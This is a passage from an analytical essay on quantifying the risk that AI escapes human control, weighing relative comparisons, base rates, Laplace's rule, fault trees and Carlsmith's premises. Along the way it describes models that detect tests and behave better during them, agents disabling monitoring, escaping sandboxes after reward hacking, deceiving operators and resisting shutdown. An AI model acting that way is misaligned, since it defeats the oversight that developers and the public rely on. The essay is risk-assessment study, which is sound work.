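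Measurement errors accumulate in the same way, unless they affect both models equally and cancel out. If each release is really 20% riskier but the tests detect only 10%, the developer will calculate that risk has risen to 2.6 times its original level after ten releases, when the true figure is 6.2. The errors are quite likely to be in the same direction every time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Suppose, in the monitoring example, that both models would switch off their monitoring in 6% of runs if they did not recognise the test. The new model recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those, so it scores 3%. The developer reports that the risk has halved, when only the model's ability to spot a test has changed.

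### From ratios to a level of risk

A chain of comparisons can be written as

$$R_n = R_0 \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n,$$

where $R_0$ is the risk from the original model, each $r$ is the ratio between one release and the one before, and $R_n$ is the risk from the latest. With the ratios above, the product is 6.2. If $R_0$ was one in a million per year, the latest model's risk is about six in a million, which many people might accept. If $R_0$ was one in a hundred, it is about 6% a year, which hardly anyone would. The ratios are the same in both cases.

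An absolute risk estimate for any one model in the chain is enough to calculate the risk for all the others. If someone could show that the sixth release carried a risk of 0.5% a year, the risk would be about 1% for the tenth and about 0.17% for the original model. But the comparison was meant to avoid the need for an absolute estimate, and any error in that estimate carries over to every other model.

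The baseline risk can also be zero when the comparison is with an older model. Early chatbots could not copy themselves to another computer, so the risk that the first capable model would do so cannot be expressed as a multiple of theirs. Tests cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a very low one. If an old model switched off its monitoring in none of 1,000 runs, its true rate could be zero or as high as about 0.3%. A new model that does so in 3% of runs is then at least ten times as likely to do it, with no upper limit on the ratio.

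Comparing a new model with an older one is a good way to notice that something is getting worse, and a developer would be careless to skip it. But the comparison cannot establish that the older model was safe enough to serve as a standard. Anthropic seems to recognise this limit. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For misaligned AI, it instead asks developers for a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe, without naming an earlier model as the baseline.

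### Whether a second system adds to the risk

The clauses about competitors are most plausible for misuse, because a criminal can switch models. If one chatbot refuses to help with an attack and an equally capable one agrees, the refusal may achieve little. Even then, as Williams and colleagues point out, the criminal has to know about the other model and be able to switch to it easily. Loss of control may not involve a criminal choosing between products, and a competitor's badly guarded model does not make a company's own model less likely to escape.

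Williams and colleagues therefore think it especially unlikely that a developer could relax its safeguards against loss of control without raising the total risk. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double the chance. More exactly, if the two are independent, the chance of at least one event is

$$1 - 0.99^2 = 1.99\%.$$

Two models built with similar methods may share faults, much as copies of one model do. If they would fail under the same conditions, adding the second may barely raise the chance that something goes wrong. But the two could also pose more risk together than the sum of their separate risks. Williams and colleagues imagine escaped systems that exchange code and strategies and become harder to control together than apart.

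How much a duplicate matters also depends on how severe the harm is. If two agents each break into a different hospital network, two sets of patients are affected, so the expected damage adds up even if both agents failed for the same reason. But for strict loss of control, a second system that would have killed everyone makes no difference if the first has already done so.

This gives the marginal argument its strongest form, and also a rather alarming consequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each have a 60% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to take control of the world, that the first such system decides the outcome, and that it has a 50% chance of being uncontrollable. The chance of disaster is

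$$(1 - 0.4^3) \times 0.5 = 46.8\%.$$

With only two developers, the risk would be 42%. Each of the three can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would lower the risk by less than five percentage points. The three contributions add up to 14.4 points, so about two-thirds of the total risk is not included in any developer's marginal risk. The whole risk would disappear if all three stopped together, but each developer leaves out that option when it takes the others' behaviour as given.

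When the risks from different models are small and independent, withdrawing one model removes almost all of the risk it carries. For example, if three independent models each carry a 1% risk of disaster, the total risk is 2.97%, and withdrawing any one of them lowers it by 0.98 percentage points. A developer can say that its model adds much less than the model's own risk only if the chance of disaster from the other models is already high, or if those models would fail together with its own. To know whether either is true, the developer needs an estimate of the absolute risk.

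## Borrowing base rates from similar events

A developer that cannot measure the absolute risk of its own model can still look at how often similar events have happened. As far as anyone knows, no AI system has permanently escaped human control. But employees have sabotaged their employers, computer worms have spread further than their creators intended, and army officers have overthrown governments. If loss of control is similar enough to one of these, the developer can use its frequency as a first estimate and adjust for the differences.

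### Choose a class, take its rate, adjust

The method comes from the psychology of prediction. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what they know about similar cases. For example, a publisher who has read the manuscript of a novel knows its plot and author, and also roughly how many copies novels sell. People rely mainly on what they know about the particular case, even when that information is scanty and unreliable. Kahneman and Tversky proposed five steps to correct this.

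1. **Choose a reference class.** A wide class has more data but mixes unlike things. A narrow one, such as books by the same author, may contain nothing as extreme as the case at hand.
2. **Find the class average** and how widely outcomes vary around it.
3. **Make an intuitive estimate** for the case at hand.
4. **Judge predictability**, meaning how closely such intuitions have matched outcomes before.
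5. **Move the estimate towards the class average**, and further if predictability is low.

The last step can be written as

$$\text{estimate} = a + r\,(g - a),$$

where $a$ is the class average, $g$ is the intuitive guess and $r$ is predictability on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novels of this type sell 5,000 copies on average, the publisher's enthusiasm points to 40,000, and $r$ is 0.2. The estimate is 5,000 + 0.2 × 35,000, or 12,000 copies. If the publisher's impressions had never had anything to do with sales, $r$ would be zero and every manuscript would get the same forecast of 5,000.

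The class average guards against a common planning mistake, which is to overlook the combined chance of many unlikely problems. If a building project faces ten possible delays, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%, but a planner who considers them one at a time finds each unlikely. The record of past projects reflects all the delays, including those nobody thought to list. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically, but planners later took up the idea. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005. The same argument applies to AI, since a developer that checks its safeguards one by one can easily miss how they will fail together.

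Loss of control is a much harder case than a novel or a railway because it has no obvious reference class. Nobody can measure $r$ either, since there are no earlier forecasts of loss of control to compare with what happened. Kahneman and Tversky accept that many problems are "essentially unique", though their examples, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, seem less extreme than this one. They suggest comparing a different quantity. The costs of developing two quite different technologies are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are easier to compare. A modeller could likewise estimate how often safeguards fail after their makers have declared them sound, instead of how often AI systems escape.

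### Sabotage, malware, coups and accidents

An AI agent inside a company resembles a trusted employee. It has passwords, it works on important systems, and nobody checks everything it does. Rates of sabotage and fraud by employees could therefore help estimate how likely a loss-of-control scenario is to start, which is the stage with the least data. But many employers keep such cases quiet and nobody can count the ones that go unnoticed, so there is no dependable general rate.

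Airlines are an exception, because a crash is hard to hide. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight deliberately flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Since the early 1990s, investigators have established or suspected a deliberate act by a pilot in perhaps half a dozen airliner crashes, out of somewhat under a billion flights. Very roughly, that is one such crash per 150 million flights, or one every five or six years.

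The comparison with pilots fails because pilots are separate people. One pilot can turn murderous without the others doing so, but a tendency to sabotage in an AI model would be present in every copy. Airlines also draw on long experience of how people go wrong when they screen pilots, and most pilots want to live.

Data on self-spreading malware could inform estimates for a later step, when an AI system has already escaped and is copying itself. By the usual estimate, the 1988 Morris worm reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. That figure describes only one worm's spread, and it can't be used to estimate how often programs escape, because nobody knows how many self-copying programs people wrote and kept contained.

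Unlike a worm, an AI agent might change its approach when defenders block it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. They add that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Figures for cleaning up after worms are therefore probably too optimistic for a capable agent.

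Coups are much better documented. Political scientists have counted nearly 500 attempts worldwide since 1950, of which about half succeeded. This success rate applies to a late step, the chance that an attempt to seize an institution works once somebody makes it. But plotters who expect to fail mostly don't try, and a plot that collapses early may never enter the count. An AI system that misjudged its chances might try more often and fail more often. It would also need some equivalent of the plotters' soldiers. A successful coup also leaves people in charge, who eventually lose power or die, so coups resemble bounded loss of control more than the strict kind.

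The space shuttle provides clear figures on accidents in a new and complex technology. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68. After the first loss, in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the risk within NASA had ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly among engineers, to 1 in 100,000 among managers. His report also cites a count of earlier rocket flights, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for the poor reliability of early rockets lowered this to about 1 in 50, and special care with parts and inspections might lower it below 1 in 100. This method, known as reference class forecasting, came much closer to the shuttle's actual loss rate than the managers' estimate did.

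Accident rates like this could inform estimates of the chance that an AI system malfunctions despite its developer's confidence. But an AI system might copy itself or resist repair, which a rocket cannot do, and AI changes faster than the shuttle, whose basic design lasted thirty years. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) makes a similar objection to borrowing from nuclear power, where technology changes slowly, while a new AI model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete within months. According to the article, no other field combines AI's rapid change, adversaries, breadth and danger to society as a whole. It recommends finance as a guide to fast-moving risks and cybersecurity as a guide to adversaries, but it covers management techniques rather than accident rates.

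Events that share a name don't necessarily belong to the same reference class either. Aviation authorities keep records of "loss of control", which can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path. Stix and colleagues found that in the nuclear industry the term can refer to a runaway chain reaction or to mislaid radioactive material, and in cybersecurity to unauthorised access to personal data. However precise the rates of these events are, they don't measure the risk of losing control of AI.

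### When a more capable species arrives

The most common analogy for strict loss of control is biological. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what humans do, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that human survival could likewise come to depend on the actions of a much more intelligent machine. This reference class could inform estimates for the last step of a scenario, in which people share the world with a more capable system they do not control.

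*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tries to estimate the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than people in all areas, by comparing its arrival to that of humans. Half of all species of megafauna (large animals) died out shortly after humans reached them. If AGI is to humans as humans were to mammoths, this base rate implies a 50% chance of human extinction.

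But humans may be an unrepresentative example of an intelligent species. There are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the other seven has wiped out another species. Averaging over all eight lowers the rate to 6.25%, and averaging over all 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.11%. He also considered mammals that people brought to islands, because they suddenly bring new abilities to a place even if they are not especially clever. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and each new herbivore had no measurable effect.

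The estimate also depends on how fast AGI acts, because humans took tens of thousands of years to do their damage. If AGI moved at the pace of a biological species, the risk over its first fifty years would be close to zero. Freitas-Groff also tried measuring time by the amount of computation a species or machine performs. By that measure, AGI would go through the equivalent of all of human history in those fifty years. He gives weight to both assumptions, so a modeller who is sure of either would get a noticeably different answer.

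Humans destroyed other species by hunting them, spreading disease and taking their land. Freitas-Groff thinks the mechanism matters less than the general pattern, in which a newcomer uses an environment without regard for its neighbours. That is reasonable, but people design AI systems, test them and choose when to release them, and mammoths had no such control over humans. He accepts that this difference could make the rates too high, but leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because a system's absolute intelligence should matter as well as its advantage over others.

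The conquest of one society by another with better weapons is a closer parallel from human history, but it seems to have no usable base rate. To estimate one, a modeller would have to count the meetings that ended in trade or stalemate as well as the conquests, and decide whether a century of gradual colonisation is one event or many.

### Estimating from a record of zero

If no analogy seems good enough, a modeller can use only the fact that the event has not happened yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this. After $S$ events in $T$ trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is

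$$\frac{S+1}{T+2}.$$

After ten years without an event, the rule gives a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, of one in the next year. It never gives zero, because it amounts to adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record.

Zabell (1989) states the two assumptions behind it, which are that the trials are independent and that every possible value of the underlying probability $p$ is equally likely at the start. For a record of $m$ trials with no event, the calculation averages $p$ over all its possible values, weighting each by the chance that it would have produced this record:

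$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^m\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,dp} = \frac{1}{m+2}.$$

Applying the rule repeatedly gives the chance of at least one event in the next $t$ trials after $N$ trials without one:

$$\frac{t}{N+t+1}.$$

After a million deployments without an event, the chance of at least one in the next million is 1,000,000/2,000,001, or almost exactly 50%. The chance in the next deployment alone is about one in a million.

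The 8% and the 50% could describe the same history. Suppose developers deployed AI systems a million times over those ten years and will deploy them another million times next year. Counting in years gives an 8% risk for next year, and counting in deployments gives 50%. If next year brought only 100,000 deployments, the yearly average for the past decade, counting in deployments would give 9%. The gap comes from growth in use, so a modeller who chooses a unit is deciding whether danger accumulates with time or with use.

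One could argue for counting by model, a third unit, because copies of a model share the same faults and so are not independent trials. If developers had released 20 models without an event and planned six more next year, this would give a 6/27, or 22%, chance of an event next year.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, deal with a narrower version of the problem. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years, and two seismologists estimate the chance of one in the next ten. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 33%. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil trace the difference to the starting assumption, since "every probability is equally likely" means something else for a decade than for a year. Their replacement gives the chance of no event in the next $t$ years, after $S$ events in a fixed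 period of $T$ years, as

$$\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-(S+1)}.$$

This gives 50% for the earthquake no matter how finely we divide the decade, and 9% for the next year after ten years without an event. It does not determine whether to measure $T$ in years or in deployments.

More seriously, the rule exaggerates the chance of unprecedented events. Before any trials, it gives 50%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb, and a 50% chance in 2003 that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, would collapse within a year. Even after ten unrelated technologies had each existed for a decade without ending the world, the rule would give a 58% chance that at least one of them would end it the next year.

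The rule also makes every event certain in the long run, because $t/(N+t+1)$ approaches one as $t$ grows. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses this apparently counterintuitive property, which assigns zero probability to a pattern holding forever. This is a large assumption to make by accident about loss of control, since people dispute whether humans could keep control indefinitely.

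*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes replacing $1/(N+2)$ with $1/(N+M+2)$, and choosing $M$ so that the first year's probability is plausible. With $M = 50$, the chance is about 2% in the first year and 1.6% after ten years without the event, when Laplace's original rule would give 8%. The starting date still matters. The original rule gives 1.4% for next year if the count starts in 1956, when AI research got its name, and 25% if it starts two years ago, on the view that earlier systems could not have escaped. The article suggests averaging over several plausible dates. It recommends using a reference class to choose $M$, so the method still requires a good analogy, even for modellers who turned to Laplace's rule because they lacked one.

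### The choice of class

Freitas-Groff used several reference classes, including the animal comparison, to estimate the risk that AGI would cause human extinction within fifty years. His main estimates are very far apart.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that once seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
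| Products with serious defects | 2 in 10 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Other alleged causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The row for inventions uses a variant of Laplace's rule, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. After $n$ inventions without an extinction, the estimated risk from the next is $0.5/(n+1)$. This would be 0.61% with a list of 81 inventions and 6.25% with a list of seven. The result depends heavily on how many past inventions count as having seemed threatening, which Freitas-Groff admits is subjective.

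Depending on how he combined the classes, his estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Changing only the averaging method moved the estimate from about 4%, with an ordinary weighted average, to 0.03%, with a geometric one. Very small numbers pull a geometric average down much more. For example, the ordinary average of 1% and 0.0001% is about 0.5%, while their geometric average is 0.01%.

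Freitas-Groff also estimated that AGI would control 5% to 60% of the resources now available to people. One of his reference classes was governments and companies, which are in a sense more capable than any individual and control 4.7% to 50% of resources, depending on the measure. Both sets of results need some caution, because he calls the work rough and because in one case the weighted average of his estimates (30.5%) is below the smallest of them (34.3%), which is impossible if the weights add up to one.

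Any event belongs to many classes, its probability differs from one class to the next, and the data do not determine which class is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that any theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions faces this problem, though people often assume it affects only those who define probability as frequency. In his view, probability is always relative to some condition, so "the probability of an AI takeover" is incomplete until a condition is given. The risk can be 6.7% given that AGI is like a newly capable species and 0.005% given that it is like an asteroid, without contradiction. Hájek concedes that this does not settle which figure to act on.

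Calling the number a personal degree of belief does not help much, because one still has to decide which facts should determine that belief. Devanesan (2023) makes this point in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* about doctors, who have to decide which facts about a patient to use.

The choice of reference class can determine the estimate before any data come in. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* uses human extinction as the class, finds a base rate of zero, and argues that estimates should start there. But nobody could have recorded a higher rate, because extinction would leave no one to record it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says that there is no reference class at all.

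Freitas-Groff responds to such "reference-class tennis" by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of their figures shows a reasonable range. Several imperfect classes can in principle bound an estimate. If AGI is more dangerous than an asteroid in every way that matters, the asteroid figure is a minimum. He thinks that figure is probably too low, because a system pursuing goals could kill survivors whom an accident would miss. But he also considers that it may be too high, since scientists have better evidence that asteroids can cause extinction than that AGI can. Without agreement on whether such figures are too low or too high, the true risk could lie outside the range they span.

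Freitas-Groff's list of reference classes is more useful for showing what an extreme view depends on. He finds that the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be, but that most of the classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50%. Someone who is nearly certain of disaster, or who puts the risk at one in a billion, therefore needs an argument about AI itself.

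The choice of reference class is easier to check when it is used for many predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem for many predictions at once but cannot solve it for a single case. A modeller might use the rate of dishonesty among employees to predict that AI agents will try to evade monitoring in 1 of 10,000 tasks. A company that runs a million tasks could then expect about 100 attempts. If its monitors reliably catch such attempts and find 3,000, the class was a bad choice, and the modeller can replace it. Extinction can happen only once, and no one would be left to correct the estimate.

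## Multiplying probabilities through the steps of a scenario

No AI system has permanently escaped human control, but smaller events that could make up such an escape have happened. Agents have broken out of test environments, intruders have used stolen passwords, and monitoring software has missed things it should have caught. If a modeller can give each step a probability, multiplying those probabilities gives an absolute risk without a pre-AI baseline or a record of past disasters.

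### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers tried this method long before anyone applied it to AI, and their early attempts went badly. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), begins with a proposal made in 1953 by a statistician at General Electric, which ran plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. The proposal was to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and estimate the probability of each. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

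In the mid-1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, sensibly did not rely on these estimates, because it understood that much of their error came from accidents in which several parts fail for the same reason.

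The first full attempt was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, or WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission. The project took three years and cost $3 million, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). No commercial reactor's core had melted, so the team had no direct data on the event it wanted to predict. It divided the reactor into pumps, valves and other parts, looked up how often such parts failed, and used engineers' judgement where it found no figures.

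The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. This probability was higher than most experts had expected, but the consequences of most accidents were smaller than expected. The team also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than a large pipe rupturing, which designers had treated as the worst case.

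Critics attacked both the calculations and the way officials presented them. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. But poker odds can be calculated exactly, and the reactor figures were very uncertain. After a congressman complained, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty. The team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred. The reviewers also doubted its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and human error added almost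 nothing to the risk. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, cooling water drained away, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps they needed. The study had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of core damage, and had predicted that the containment building would hold. It had not listed this sequence, though it had analysed a reactor with a different design.

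A single accident is weak evidence about a frequency. The year before, Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of operation for the largest commercial reactors. If the total had reached about 400 by March 1979, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would have made a core melt by then about 2% likely. A rate of 1 in 4,000, at the pessimistic end of the study's range, would have made it about 10% likely. The accident is therefore slight evidence that the central figure was too low, but it supports the study's ranking of dangers much more clearly than its numbers. Bartel adds that a larger NRC study in 1990 got similar results and found the plants somewhat safer. The analysts for that study had 15 more years of research and operating data, and nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that escape.

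### Trees, networks and simulations

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the event to be avoided and works backwards to its causes. It joins them with "and" gates, where all the causes have to occur, and "or" gates, where any one is enough. Suppose the event is that an AI agent copies itself out of a company unnoticed. It needs a way out, which could be a badly configured test environment (2% likely) or a stolen password (3%), and the monitoring has to miss it (10%). If these are independent, the probability is

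$$(1 - 0.98 \times 0.97) \times 0.10 \approx 0.5\%.$$

An event tree works forwards from the same event to its possible outcomes. If the developer finds the copy within a day in 80% of cases, and a hosting company shuts it down in 90% of the rest, the copy keeps spreading in 2% of escapes (0.2 × 0.1). The chance of the whole sequence is then about 1 in 10,000. A diagram that joins the two trees at the central event is called a bowtie.

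The tree would still be of some use even if all the invented numbers were wrong. Both ways out require the monitoring to fail, so halving its miss rate halves the risk, whereas fixing the test environment cuts it by only about 40%. Lewis and colleagues recommended this kind of use where data are poor. They advised finding out how accidents could unfold, stating the limits of knowledge, and not putting figures on things that nobody can quantify.

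A Bayesian network is more flexible. It represents each uncertain matter as a node, with arrows from the nodes that influence it. Every node has a table that gives its probability for each combination of those influences. When evidence arrives about one node, the modeller can update the probabilities of the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set risk thresholds. But the tables grow quickly. A node with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated values.

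For AI, the numbers in either case usually come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining estimates from specialists. Murray and colleagues use one called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first study the question and privately give their lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimates. They then see one another's answers without names, discuss the differences, and privately estimate again. The organiser combines the second set of answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree and the most senior person has less influence.

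The procedure can reduce some social pressures, but it cannot give the experts experience they lack. Lewis and colleagues defended the use of judgement by pointing to horse racing, where the final odds match the results very closely over the long run. They worried about judgement only where there was no experience at all, as with the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. Most of the early steps in a loss-of-control scenario are probably more like the pressure vessel case than like horse racing. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as extra estimators, after checking them against human experts. That would be an odd choice for loss of control, because people disagree partly about whether such models are honest.

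The experts give a range for each step, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result is the median, and the range containing the central 90% of results indicates the uncertainty. The median can be well below the average when a few results are very large. Some readers of the Reactor Safety Study mistook the median for the average and thought the predicted risk was lower than it was.

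### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in 2021). He considers AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic position. He assigns a probability to each premise, assuming that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
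|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
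| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first five premises are enough to estimate the risk of permanent loss of control, since the sixth is a judgement about how bad that loss would be.

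The strongest argument for this method is that people with very different totals can find the premise they disagree about, which would be hard to do from the totals alone. Someone who thinks advanced AI is now almost inevitable might raise the first premise to 95%, but that would only raise the product from about 5% to 7.5%. The third and fifth premises leave more room for disagreement. Raising both from 40% to 80%, with the others at their original values, would give about 21%.

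But the product is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%, a nearly sevenfold difference. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% as the probability that a future technology will be difficult to make safe.

The division into premises is also a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out a closely related argument, but has a separate premise that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. It is reasonable to ask about this, but listing it separately gives the modeller another probability to multiply.

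### Bands, barriers and live monitoring

One response to false precision is to use ranges from the start. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed this in 2025 in an adaptation of nuclear risk assessment to AI. They begin with a system's features, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how these could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms. According to Murray and colleagues, the assessor then places each scenario in a ten-level table that combines a severity level with a band of likelihood, and the levels span orders of magnitude. The suggested formula is

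$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}),$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". The middle factor suits a criminal with a chatbot better than an AI system that acts on its own, though a modeller could replace "misuse" with "harmful use by the system itself".

Wide bands are easier to defend than exact figures, but multiplying them makes them even wider. If each of the three factors lies between 1% and 10%, their product can lie anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues, so this is not an independent endorsement.

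A preprint of June 2026, which has not been through peer review, goes to the other extreme. It is a bowtie model that puts the chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of just 11.3% to 14.4%. The model has six threats, including deception by the AI, self-improvement and resistance to shutdown, and each has two or three barriers against it. For deception the calculation is a 20% chance that the threat arises, times the chances that three barriers fail:

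$$0.20 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.45 = 2.7\%$$

Adding the six threats gives 12.4% at the central values, and the simulation moves this up slightly because some of the ranges are lopsided.

The narrow interval is misleading because the simulation draws every input independently in each of its 1,000 runs, so high values for some tend to cancel low values for others. But experts who underestimate one danger from AI may well underestimate the rest. With every input at the bottom of the preprint's own ranges, the total is about 4%, and with every input at the top it is about 30%. In the preprint's sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities to their low or high values changed the result to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the 90% interval.

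The inputs are also weak. According to the model's notes, several of the failure rates are inferences with no direct source. The estimate of a 60% chance that containment fails draws on role-playing games in which one person pretended to be an AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. Some of the barriers, such as a global protocol for shutting AI down in an emergency, do not exist yet.

The severity score also seems to contain a mistake. The preprint gives an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if people lose control, and presents this as evidence that the barriers after the event work well. But by its own formula, the score already includes the 12.8% chance that the event happens. Without that factor, the score is about 14, above the scale's maximum of 10, because the model adds up six consequences that could occur together. The calculation therefore does not support the reassuring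 conclusion about severity.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a model that runs alongside an AI system in use. The model predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, detects prediction errors, infers what might have caused them, and updates its beliefs. It divides the risk among the system's data, hardware and software, and can restrict whichever part appears to be responsible. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, but the model cannot observe expected harm or the probabilities of harmful outcomes, so it infers ratings for the three components from behaviour. This could be a good way to notice that a system has changed, but it is less suited to estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. A system that behaved well until it had an opportunity to escape might cause no prediction errors beforehand.

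Other recent models concentrate on agents. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation prompted by that year's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, multiplies five probabilities:

- the agent exploits a flaw in how its task is scored;
- it gets out of its test environment;
- it obtains access it can use;
- it keeps that access;
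- nobody detects it.

At least some of these steps have now happened, so a modeller has more evidence than Carlsmith had. But the incident cannot show how often each step happens, because it is not a random sample of the times an agent might have escaped.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats safe stopping and loss of control as outcomes that compete while an agent works. Suppose that at each action the agent has a 0.1% chance of getting out of control and a 0.9% chance of stopping safely. If it can run for as long as it likes, loss of control comes first in 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%, of runs. With a limit of 100 actions, the figure is

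$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.99^{100}) \approx 6.3\%.$$

A test that stops after 100 actions would therefore understate the risk from an agent that works for days. The example also shows that an agent can become safer by stopping sooner when a task is impossible, even if it is no less inclined to escape.

### When one cause makes every step likely

Multiplication is straightforward when steps are independent. If a scenario has five independent steps, each with a 30% chance, the probability of all five is

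$$0.3^5 = 0.24\%.$$

Now suppose the steps share a hidden cause. There is a 30% chance that the AI system is skilled at deception and uses that skill against its operators. If so, each step is 90% likely. If not, each is about 4.3% likely, which keeps the average for every step at 30%. The probability of all five is now

$$0.3 \times 0.9^5 + 0.7 \times 0.043^5 \approx 17.7\%.$$

This is 73 times the first answer, although an expert asked about any one step would give the same 30% in both cases. If we know only that each of five steps has a 30% chance, the probability of the whole sequence could be anywhere from zero to 30%.

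A real example comes from the reactor study, which estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion times (10⁻¹²). If one failure in a hundred affected all the rods, the figure would be one in a million (10⁻⁶). The study used the geometric average of the two, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the "degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, roughly 500 times as much. Inspectors also found the entire shutdown system of a German reactor out of action during a test. From that one case, NRC staff calculated a failure rate four to five times the study's estimate for such systems.

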